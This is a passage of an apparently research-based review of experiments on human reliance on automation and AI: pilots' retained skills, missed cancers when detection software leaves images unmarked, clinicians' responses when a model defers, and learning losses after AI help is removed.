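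In his talk, Wickens cites a 2014 meta-analysis he carried out with Onnasch, Li and Manzey, which combined experiments that varied how much the automation did. People with more automation performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They also had a poorer grasp of what was going on, although that effect was weak, and Wickens cautions that the correlation does not prove that the poorer grasp caused the worse performance.

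One experiment used a simulated robotic arm of the kind astronauts use. Some people steered it entirely by hand, some followed an on-screen orange line showing the right path, and others had an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice and six trials without a fault, the system received the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The autopilot had given the best results until then, but its users handled the failure worst. The orange line alone had helped people during normal operation and put them at little disadvantage when it was wrong.

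By the same reasoning, a doctor should be better prepared to work without an AI system that scores the likelihood of pneumonia than without one that names the drug to prescribe, because a doctor given only a score still has to decide whether to treat. This is an inference, though, since the robot-arm experiment tested wrong guidance rather than missing guidance.

Wickens thinks designers can reduce the harm when automation fails, without giving up its benefits, by letting people see the information it uses. In experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that suggested how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good suggestions, it recommended sending an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes. Those with the side view handled this first failure much better than those without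 it, and correctly answered more questions about where the aircraft were.

### What airline pilots retained

The people in these experiments had used their aids for a few hours at most, whereas airline pilots have used automation for years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a full flight simulator. The researchers switched different parts of the automation off and on. A 747 pilot in the other seat carried out routine requests but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

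The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, although only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. When they flew the arrival without either, they went off course on one of 48 occasions. They strayed too far from their assigned speed on seven, compared with four on full autopilot, and from their altitude on five, compared with one. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of automation during the arrival, though a study of 16 pilots could miss a moderate one.

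Navigation was much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the computer that normally manages the route, which none of them still practised. All but one tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six did not fly the charted heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Four did not descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Only one of the 16 made none of the errors the researchers were looking for.

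Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults and, without telling the pilots, disabled the warnings that would normally signal them. The pilots therefore had no reason to think that the warning system was off.

| Instrument fault | Pilots who remarked on it | Who checked other instruments | Who diagnosed it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter responding late | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
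| Wrong heading on one indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
| Wrong airspeed on every indicator | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% came close to a stall |

In 47 of 48 cases, the pilots noticed that something was wrong. Skitka's students did far worse at noticing, but they were novices handling several tasks at once, whereas the pilots were experts under observation, and an experimenter asked about their thoughts roughly every two minutes. However, the pilots often failed to follow up. When the altimeter lagged, five pilots did not compare it with a working one elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude.

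These results weaken the assumption that a person who notices a problem will handle it. During the airspeed fault, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. A doctor could likewise notice that a patient's scores look odd, mention this to a nurse, and keep using them.

Pilots' answers about what they were thinking add to the attentional account. They were thinking about matters unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% of the time when flying by hand with the flight director off. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. The correlations could also arise because some people are more distractible and would have made more errors even if they had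 never flown an automated aircraft.

The study did not measure deskilling directly, because the researchers had no scores from before the pilots began using automation. They cite a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft surprisingly well, but they were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of their position. This supports the idea that thinking skills need more frequent practice than manual skills, though four months away from flying is different from years of flying with automation.

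Pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than pilots who said it did not. Casner and colleagues think such training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, a hospital that rehearses the same outage every year may mostly be preparing its staff for that outage.

### Hand-flying, navigation and moral judgment

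Casner told Inside Science that pilots who turn everything off have to build, rely on and update a picture of where they are and where they should be going. He called this "flat-out intellectual work". Much of moral judgment at work is similar. A doctor deciding whether to put the breathless patient on a ventilator has to connect what the patient said last week with her condition now, notice that her son wants something else, and find out who is entitled to decide and how much time there is. The doctor may know that patients can refuse treatment and still fail to apply that here, much as four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had said aloud.

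Other parts of morality are more like hand-flying. Most adults tell the truth about small things and avoid needless cruelty without thinking, because they have done so since childhood. If moral skills fade as the pilots' skills seem to have done, years of AI advice would leave those habits mostly intact. Doctors would remain kind and honest, but would be more likely to miss a moral problem in an unfamiliar case, or to start following one up and not finish.

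That prediction rests on an analogy, since none of these experiments tested moral judgment. Moral judgment may also fade less than navigation skill, because doctors weigh promises and other people's wishes at home, while pilots have little use for radio beacons outside the cockpit. Vallor and Hovd disagree about whether this practice at home helps doctors with a patient's treatment, and flight simulator experiments cannot settle that question.

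### Limits of simulator evidence

The students in Skitka's main experiment used the monitor for about 67 minutes, which is long enough for people to stop checking but far too short for a skill to decay. Of the experiments described here, only those with Casner's pilots tested people after years of automation. Those experiments had no earlier scores for comparison, so they could not show how much skill the pilots had lost.

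Simulated systems also tend to fail unusually often. The monitor in Skitka's experiment failed to announce an event or gave a wrong instruction twelve times in little more than an hour. If the attentional account is right, people should check a more reliable system less, so they might miss an even larger share of its rare failures. But a nurse who has known a ward for years may notice signs of trouble that a student at an unfamiliar screen could not.

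Researchers in these studies could count errors because they controlled the simulated events and knew which responses were correct. Decisions in the ventilator case can't be scored this way, but researchers can still use the same design. They could give one group advice on a moral dilemma, withdraw it from another, and compare how quickly people decide and what reasons they give.

Simulator experiments are least informative about whether people are willing to act without the aid. Students earning course credit lose nothing by pressing the wrong button, and everyone in a simulator knows that the researchers expect them to act. A doctor who gives a drug during an outage may later have to explain the decision to the patient's family or to a court. If that doctor takes longer than usual to prescribe, they may be alert and know what to do, but be waiting for the system to come back and confirm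 it.

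## Experiments in which the system gives no recommendation

Unlike an outage, which a doctor waiting for the system to come back knows about, missing alerts and abstentions happen while the system is running. Breast screening is well suited to studying missing alerts because biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. Two experiments tested whether people decide as they would have without AI when the system abstains, and their results suggest different answers.

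### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, a trained reader examines mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Detection software can mark suspicious areas on a copy of the images. An early program, R2 ImageChecker, placed an average of about two marks per case. It was designed to draw attention to things a reader might overlook, not to help the reader judge whether something visible was cancer.

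A British trial with 50 readers found that the program did not significantly change their average performance. But the trial included only about 16 cancers that the program had missed, too few to show how readers cope with its failures. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, therefore put together 60 new cases, including 30 cancers and many cases that the program had got wrong. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the program's output. They did so badly that the researchers gave the same cases to 19 other readers without the program, to find out whether the cases were simply hard.

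| Cases | Correct decisions with the program | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 21% | 46% |
| 12 healthy women with a mark | 92% | 87% |
| 18 healthy women with no mark | 94% | 88% |

The cases were hard. Readers without the program missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, and readers with it missed almost four in five. Six experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the images. Excluding those six, readers with the program judged 33% of the unmarked cancers correctly, compared with 54% for readers without it.

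The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers without the program recalled more women of every kind, including healthy ones, so they may have been more willing to recall women in general. That probably explains part of the gap but not all, because the groups differed by 25 percentage points on unmarked cancers and by only 9 on correctly marked ones. The group with the program also had twice as many radiologists (12 against 6), which should have helped it if anything.

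### How a missing mark comes to mean "all clear"

The readers had some reason to find a missing mark reassuring. In the original trial, the program marked most cases, leaving between 7 and 13 unmarked in each set of 60. Only one or two of the unmarked cases in each set were cancers, although cancers made up a third of the trial's cases overall. A reader who learned from this to expect unmarked cases to be normal would usually have been right.

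In the new set, however, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, and nobody had told the readers that the program would perform worse. Only ten readers filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, but it had risen from about 30% to 67%. Five found the program's marks more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

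Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may stop searching too soon and never see the abnormality, or may see it, notice that the program has not marked it, and decide that it must be harmless. In the second case, the reader is using the program for diagnosis, which it was not designed for.

The original trial offers some support for the second explanation. Its readers judged every case both with and without the program. When they were unsure about a healthy woman without the program, they tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. The researchers found no such systematic shift for women with cancer. They caution that experts often change their minds when they see a case twice, so some of the variation may be chance.

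A hospital would need different remedies for these two errors. If a nurse does not check a patient because no sepsis alert has appeared, a rule requiring regular checks of every patient might help. The rule would do less for a nurse who checked the patient, thought they seemed unwell, and then dismissed that impression because there was no alert. This nurse may well have been able to assess the problem, but was unwilling to act on a judgment that the system did not support.

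### Testing missing cues with untrained volunteers

Psychologists at the University of Warwick built a simpler version of the task to test more people on rare cancers. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, taught volunteers to look for a few specific masses in real mammograms. People missed fewer masses when the software gave a correct cue, but they missed a large proportion when the cue was wrong or absent. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, report that people in the 2017 study missed more cancers when the software failed than when they had never used it.

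Even without software, people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In an earlier laboratory study that the Warwick researchers cite, people missed 7% of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30% of targets that appeared in 1% of images. One reason is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Kunar and colleagues put the share of British screening mammograms that show cancer at 0.86%, so a reader who assumes that an unmarked image is normal will nearly always be right. When the reader is wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed until the woman has symptoms or returns for her next screening, up to three years later. Readers therefore get very little feedback that could teach them to distrust a missing mark.

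A missing cue can do more harm than a misplaced one. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports an experiment in which volunteers looked at sets of 1,000 images, each set containing 100 cancers. The software highlighted 60 of the cancers, put a box in the wrong place on the images of another 20, and showed no box for the remaining 20. People missed the most cancers when there was no box. Similarly, readers in the British study were 13 points less accurate than readers who had no program when the marks were in the wrong place, and 25 points less accurate when there were no marks.

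In the simulator experiment by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, by contrast, wrong advice harmed performance more than "automation gone" did, probably because participants already had a problem to diagnose. In a screening task, people first have to find out whether there is a problem. A box in the wrong place at least gives them a reason to look carefully at the image, and they may then find the cancer.

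However, the volunteers were not always careful. Kunar discarded 14% of the responses in this experiment because they took either less than 0.2 seconds or more than 30 seconds. Someone clicking through 1,000 images for a small payment may rely on the boxes more than a radiologist would, although the British study found a similar problem among professionals.

*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) reports four experiments with 152 volunteers. In two of them, a message appeared only when the software flagged a possible cancer. In the other two, every image had a message, such as "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent", so nobody had to guess what a missing cue meant. People missed more cancers when every image had a message, and whether they found a cancer depended more on whether the software had flagged it. An incorrect all-clear therefore seems to mislead people even more than a missing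 cue does.

That result is less clear than it sounds, because in one of the two experiments without an all-clear message, people missed more of the cancers that the software had flagged than of those it had not. Over-reliance would produce the opposite pattern. Patterson and Kunar could not explain this finding, which accounts for some of the difference between the two designs. They also had no group working without the software, so they could not tell how many cancers people would have missed on their own.

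Warnings do not reliably solve the problem either. Kunar and Watson warned some volunteers that the software could cause them to miss a cancer. A mild warning had little effect. A stronger one, which also told people to ignore the cues, reduced the number of masses they missed when the software was wrong, but only when half of the images contained a mass. When one in ten did, which is still far more often than cancer appears in real screening, the warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

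### Selective prediction and its hidden assumption

If people misread a missing alert, a designer could have the system abstain openly instead. In the simplest form of selective prediction, the team of person and model works as follows:

team(x) = m(x) if the model answers, or h(x) if it abstains

Here x is the case, m(x) is the model's answer and h(x) is the person's. If the model abstains on a share r of all cases, the accuracy of the team is:

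team accuracy = (1 − r) × (model's accuracy on the cases it answers) + r × (person's accuracy on the rest)

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) applied this to photographs from the Serengeti in Tanzania. Motion-triggered cameras there take far more pictures than conservationists can look through, and roughly seven in ten contain no animal. The model gives each picture a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to show an animal. Scores near either end mean the model is confident, so the researchers had it abstain when the score fell between two thresholds. They tried many pairs of thresholds on pictures people had already labelled, and looked for the pair that made the human-AI team most accurate without leaving too many pictures to people.

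On those pictures, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have reached 99.4%, so combining them could have improved accuracy. The researchers chose to have the model abstain on about 1% of pictures. They estimated that this would cut the work from about 300 hours a month to 3.

The weak point in the formula is h(x), the person's answer. Researchers usually estimate the person's accuracy on the cases where the model abstains by using answers that people gave earlier, when no AI was involved. This assumes that people would give the same answers after seeing a message that a model had looked at the case and abstained. If the message changes how people decide, the estimate is wrong, and the formula should instead use the person's answer given the message. Researchers can only measure that by showing people the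 message.

Such an error can be easy to miss in the team's overall accuracy. If a model abstains on 1% of cases and people become 10 percentage points less accurate on those cases, the team's accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, even though patients in that 1% face the full 10-point drop.

A doctor using a decision aid makes the final decision on every patient, so the first half of the formula must also change to the doctor's accuracy after seeing the model's score. The assumption about abstention stays the same.

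### Wildlife photographs

Bondi and colleagues tested the assumption on 198 people recruited online. Each person judged 80 photographs on which the model had abstained, and said how sure they were that an animal was present. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the model's best guess was right exactly half the time. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both the message and the guess.

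| Accuracy | Without the model's guess | With the model's guess |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the model had deferred | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Told that the model had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

(The figures in the right-hand column follow from averages that the researchers report.)

People did 3.5 percentage points better when they were told that the model had deferred. The researchers think that people took this as a sign that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder. The researchers did not measure how long people looked, which would have helped to test this.

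Showing the model's guess made people less accurate. Seeing the guess without any mention of deferral lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points when it was wrong and raised it by only 5.1 points when it was right. The photographs that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for people too. Before people saw the guess, about 70% of their answers already agreed with it when it was right, but only 45% did when it was wrong, so wrong guesses could change a larger share of answers. People also followed the guess more often when they were unsure. A system that abstains should therefore probably not show its guess.

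The comparison with "no message" is weakened because the photographs without a message were mixed in with the others, and everyone knew that an AI was involved. Someone who had just seen "AI model deferred" on one photograph and nothing on the next might have assumed that the model had found the second one easy, and looked at it less carefully. Some of the 3.5 points could come from people doing worse without a message than they would have with no AI at all.

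### Patients with respiratory failure

The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues had a proper baseline. Each of the 259 clinicians judged nine patients with acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI and the other six with an AI system. Of these clinicians, 125 were randomly assigned to see all the AI's scores, including wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores that were likely to mislead them.

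The researchers used the correct diagnoses, which they already knew, to choose which scores to withhold, rather than relying on the model to flag its own likely errors. They withheld 28 of the 135 scores. About one in ten of these was correct, because a real system would sometimes abstain unnecessarily. The abstentions were still far better targeted than a hospital could expect in practice, so any harm from abstention in the study came mainly from how clinicians responded to the message.

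The following results are for those 28 scores only.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Misleading scores clearly did harm. With the scores withheld, treatment accuracy recovered to 55%, not significantly different from the 62% clinicians achieved without AI. Abstention prevented the extra unneeded treatments that the misleading scores had caused, but not the extra missed ones. Out of 100 diseases of this sort that need treatment, clinicians without AI would leave 31 untreated, and clinicians who saw the deferral message would leave 42 untreated, about as many as if they had seen the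 misleading scores.

For the breathless patient described at the start, this could mean that the doctor treats her heart failure and lung disease, which have scores on the screen, but gives no antibiotics for her pneumonia, on which the model deferred. Jabbour and colleagues note that leaving a cause of respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient does not have.

The message, or the scores around it, seems to have changed how clinicians judged the evidence. They had worked without AI only a few minutes earlier, so they can't have lost the skill to treat these patients. They also knew there was a decision to make, because the survey asked them about each disease and each drug.

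The researchers offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the disease was absent, even though they had ticked a box saying that it didn't mean this. Or the scores on the screen may have made the other two diseases come to mind more easily, so that the third seemed less likely. Either explanation would make clinicians lean towards "absent", and the diagnoses fit that pattern. With the score withheld, clinicians missed more diseases and wrongly diagnosed fewer, although neither change was statistically significant. The treatment decisions fit less well, because clinicians missed more needed treatments without giving fewer unneeded ones.

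Clinicians also rated the patients as slightly more difficult when a score was withheld, at an average of 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.17 without AI. The message in the wildlife study may have made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult picture. If so, the same expectation did not stop the clinicians from missing treatments.

Clinicians' treatment decisions were still more accurate overall with the AI than without it. Clinicians also saw the other 107 scores, which were mostly right and raised their treatment accuracy from 76% to 83% in the group with abstention. Weighting the two kinds of score by their number gives an overall accuracy of roughly 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with abstention. However, this comparison counts a missed treatment and an unneeded one as equally bad.

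### Why the two experiments differ

The deferral message improved people's accuracy on the photographs, but clinicians missed more treatments after seeing one. One difference is how much the system withheld. In the photograph task, the message replaced the model's entire output, and people had only one question to answer. The clinicians still saw scores for the other diseases, which could draw their attention away from the disease with no score. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that results from systems that show either everything or nothing don't directly carry over to systems that withhold part of their output.

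The participants also differed. Laypeople looking for a gazelle in long grass can do better by looking longer, but a clinician who looks longer at a chest X-ray may still not know whether the shadow on it is pneumonia. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two experts who had worked with the Serengeti pictures. The deferral message helped both, but two people are too few to show whether expertise matters. The researchers doubt that their results would hold for other data or other uses of AI.

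The studies may also disagree less than they seem to, because the wildlife study mainly reports overall accuracy, which can hide a change in one kind of mistake. The clinicians' overall diagnostic accuracy was almost the same with abstention as without AI, and the rise in missed treatments appeared only when the researchers separated the two kinds of mistake.

### Clinicians who had used AI before

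Abstention seemed to harm mainly clinicians who had never used a decision support tool at work. Among these 181, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% when scores were withheld. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and treatment accuracy recovered fully.

Jabbour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. The clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Being a physician probably does not explain the difference, since missed treatments rose by about as much among physicians (11 points) as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). If the difference is real, perhaps people learn from experience that a system has gaps they have to fill, which would run against the worry that using AI makes people worse at deciding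 without it.

More importantly, only four of these 78 clinicians said they used one of the tools for at least half of their patients. The result may show that occasional use teaches people what a system can and cannot do, but it is almost no evidence about doctors who have had a score on the screen for every patient for years.

### How far to trust the rise in missed treatments

The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as the main outcome, and on that measure abstention worked as its designers hoped. The rise in missed treatments is statistically significant, but it is one of several results the researchers examined, and the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for missed treatments is 22% to 42% without AI and 31% to 53% with abstention.

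The order of the cases is a more serious problem. The three patients without AI always came first, so clinicians might have missed more treatments later because they were tired or hurried towards the end of the 20-minute survey. Missed treatments rose by almost the same amount in both groups, whether the scores were misleading or withheld, as would be expected if clinicians were tiring. But clinicians did not miss more treatments when the AI showed good scores, so tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the good scores may have offset it. A third group that judged all nine patients without AI would have shown how much the order mattered.

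The survey also had a mistake in case selection that showed some clinicians the same patient twice, first among the three initial cases without AI and later with it. The researchers discovered this after collecting the data. They repeated the analysis without the second appearance of each patient, found no effect on the results, and kept all the responses. They had also excluded 13 people who finished the survey suspiciously fast at an odd hour and did not reply when asked to confirm their medical training.

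Finally, these were written cases in an online survey, so no patient suffered if a clinician left out a drug. On a real ward, a doctor who sees the deferral message could order another test, ask a colleague, or look at the patient again in an hour, which might lead to fewer missed treatments. A busy doctor might also read the message less carefully than someone who has just had to tick a box explaining it.

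### When the open question is a moral one

None of these experiments had an AI abstain on a moral question, so anything they suggest about moral judgment is an inference.

Suppose a system gives the doctor the breathless patient's chances of survival with and without a ventilator, but states that it makes no recommendation about whether to use one. The screen would not show the wishes the patient expressed to a nurse last week. If visible scores drew clinicians' attention away from the disease with no score, visible survival figures might draw the doctor's attention away from those wishes. But the notice could also make the doctor slow down and think, as Bondi and colleagues suspected happened with the photographs.

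The reason a system abstains may matter a lot. When a model defers on one particular patient's pneumonia score, it is natural to wonder what about that patient led it to defer. If a system never advises on ventilation, every patient gets the same notice, so the notice contains no information about this patient, and a doctor who knows that has less reason to read anything into it.

A missing alert could be more dangerous. A program that flags patients whose treatment may conflict with their recorded wishes would flag nothing for a patient whose record omits her remark about ventilators. A doctor who felt uneasy about her son's demand might then decide that there was no real conflict, just as some readers may have decided that an unmarked spot on a mammogram was harmless. The doctor might never discover the mistake, whereas the readers might find out years later that they had been wrong.

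To test this, researchers could give doctors the same written case with no AI, with a notice that the system makes no recommendation, or with a program that has flagged nothing. They could count how many doctors in each group mention the patient's remark, how many make the decision themselves, and how many pass it to someone else.

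## Experiments that give people AI help and then remove it

Clinicians in the deferral experiment had worked without AI only minutes before they saw their first score. The experiment therefore showed how they reacted to a missing score, but not whether using AI for a while leaves people worse at a task once the AI is removed. Researchers test this by giving some people an AI system, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it.

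### The comparison that counts

In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same test with no help. Random assignment should make the two groups about equally good at the start, so a difference on the test should come from how they practised.

The drop in performance when the AI disappears means little by itself. Suppose doctors diagnose 85% of patients correctly with an AI system and 70% on the day it fails. Those 15 points show how much the system was helping. If similar doctors who never had the system also get 70%, its users are no worse off for having used it. If those other doctors get 78%, the users are 8 points worse than they would have been:

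cost of earlier help = unaided score of people who never had help − unaided score of people who had it

Everyday records rarely allow a fair comparison of people's work with and without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot analysis in which students scored much higher on assignments they could do with AI than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to AI.

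Even in a well-run experiment, a lower test score in the AI group can have several causes. People who practised without AI have probably improved, so the AI group may have learned less without losing any skill they already had. A single test also cannot show whether a loss lasts, and a loss must last to count as deskilling. The design does not test noticing, because participants know they are taking a test.

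### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) reported an early experiment of this kind, with nearly a thousand students, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the procedure. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey each had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

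During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT at the time. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but also had the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of the answer.

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group during practice, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor students did about as well as that group. Based on the published standard error, the true loss for the GPT Base students could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%.

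The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in whether they gave answers. When the researchers repeatedly asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so it may have taught students bad maths. To check, they tested whether students did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem that GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its reasoning errors, by far the most common kind, made no significant difference. Bastani and colleagues therefore think the main problem was that students used GPT Base as a "crutch" and did not work through the material.

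The students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam performance, but it had not. If doctors are similar, their own judgments of whether they could manage without their AI system would be unreliable.

### Fractions and reading questions

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 adults in the United States for three online experiments. Unlike the Turkish students, who were learning new material, these adults were tested on things most of them had learned years before.

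In the first experiment, people worked through 12 fraction problems that became gradually harder. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get a correct reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, wrong answers carried no penalty, and pay did not depend on the number of correct answers.

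People who had used the AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for the control group. But the comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that check by copying from the AI. After all exclusions, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, which had lost many of its weakest people.

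The second experiment fixed this by using a short pretest, which everyone took without help, to decide whom to exclude. The researchers lost about the same share of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it before the test, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. It was about the same size among people who had answered every pretest question correctly.

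The third experiment used reading questions in the style of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Each question gave two short texts with different positions, for example on whether bus lanes slow commuters down, and asked how one text's author would respond to the other text. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it.

| Results on the last three problems | Solved after AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after AI | Skipped by controls |
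|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the most trustworthy estimate for fractions, and the effect is small. The effect for reading is larger, but that estimate comes from far fewer people.

In the fraction tests, the first of the three test problems was identical to one from the practice phase. People in the control group who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier may have remembered how, while people who had pasted in the AI's answer would have had less to remember. Remembering less about one problem is a real drawback of using the AI, but it is not a general decline in the ability to do fractions.

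### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used it.

| Use of the AI in the second experiment | People | Solved in the test | Skipped in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |
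| Control group, which had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for answers did worst, and people who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the beginning, and the result doesn't show that hints are harmless. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on the pretest, but its three easy questions can't measure much.

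The people who ignored the AI solved 12 percentage points more of the test problems than the control group, although both groups practised in much the same way, without AI. Most of that gap probably comes from the kind of person who turns down free answers. This is a reason for caution about the people who asked only for hints. They may also have been keener than average, and might have beaten the control group if they had never had the AI.

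The Turkish trial is better evidence on this point because classes did not choose their chatbot. Students whose chatbot gave hints did about as well in the exam as students with no AI, and students whose chatbot would give answers did worse. The chatbots also differed in accuracy, which complicates the comparison. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tests feedback meant to discourage people from asking for answers.

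### Giving up on a problem

Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation, separate from ability. Anyone could type in a guess without penalty, so a person who skipped had chosen not to try. Unlike most studies of automation, their experiments measure whether people are willing to decide.

The researchers scored a skipped problem as wrong, so the share of problems solved depends on both ability and willingness to try. Their figures allow a rough separation of the two. Of the problems they attempted, the AI group solved 71% in the first experiment and the control group 83%. The shares were 79% and 83% in the second experiment, and 83% and 90% in the reading experiment. If people would have done as well on the problems they skipped as on those they tried, the AI group's extra skipping accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the groups in each experiment. People probably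 skipped the problems they found hardest, so skipping would account for less.

For the same reason, skipping reflects how fresh a skill is as well as how willing people are to try. Someone who has half forgotten how to divide fractions has to put in more effort than someone who did it by hand five minutes ago, and is more likely to skip the problem. The difference in skipping was also not statistically significant in the second experiment, the largest and best controlled of the fraction studies.

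Liu and colleagues suggest two ways in which AI might make people give up sooner. People who have just seen a machine solve problems in seconds may feel that several minutes of work is too long. They may also not find out what they can do, because they never struggle with a problem and then solve it. The experiments did not test either explanation.

A doctor can put off a decision about the breathless patient by waiting for the system to come back, ordering another test, or leaving it to the next shift, but can't simply skip it. The doctor also has much better reasons to persist than someone who earns a few dollars for a 15-minute survey regardless of their answers. The skipping results may therefore show only that people put less effort into a task that doesn't matter to them just after seeing an easier way to do it.

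### Logic puzzles with pay for correct answers

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) did give people a reason to try. Their 124 participants, all with university degrees, earned a bonus for each logic puzzle they solved. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order using five clues.

Participants first worked alone for about eight minutes. For the next 20 minutes, some could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object but deducted a small number of points. The deduction was smaller for one group than for another, and a third group had no button. Everyone then worked alone again.

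In the final phase, the three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The group that had received cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had help and 87 for the group that had received expensive help. All three groups had become much faster at placing objects correctly since the first phase. The cheap-help group improved least, but its difference from the no-help group was statistically significant only under a lenient test.

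Nobody in this experiment seems to have become worse at logic puzzles by using AI. At most, people with cheap help learned a little less than they could have. The weaker effect might be due to the pay, the kind of help, or how little people used it. The button gave one position and left people to work out the rest, and the published numbers imply that 33 of the 82 people who had the button never pressed it.

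Wu and colleagues also report that people who asked for help did worse afterwards than people who did not, at 3.42 correct objects per minute compared with 3.86. This comparison has the same weakness as the one between answers and hints, because people who found the puzzles hard had more reason to ask. When the researchers used a statistical model to account for how good each person had been at the start, the number of requests had no relation to how much people improved. The share of time people spent thinking for themselves before asking did predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers, although again the researchers had not assigned anyone to think for longer.

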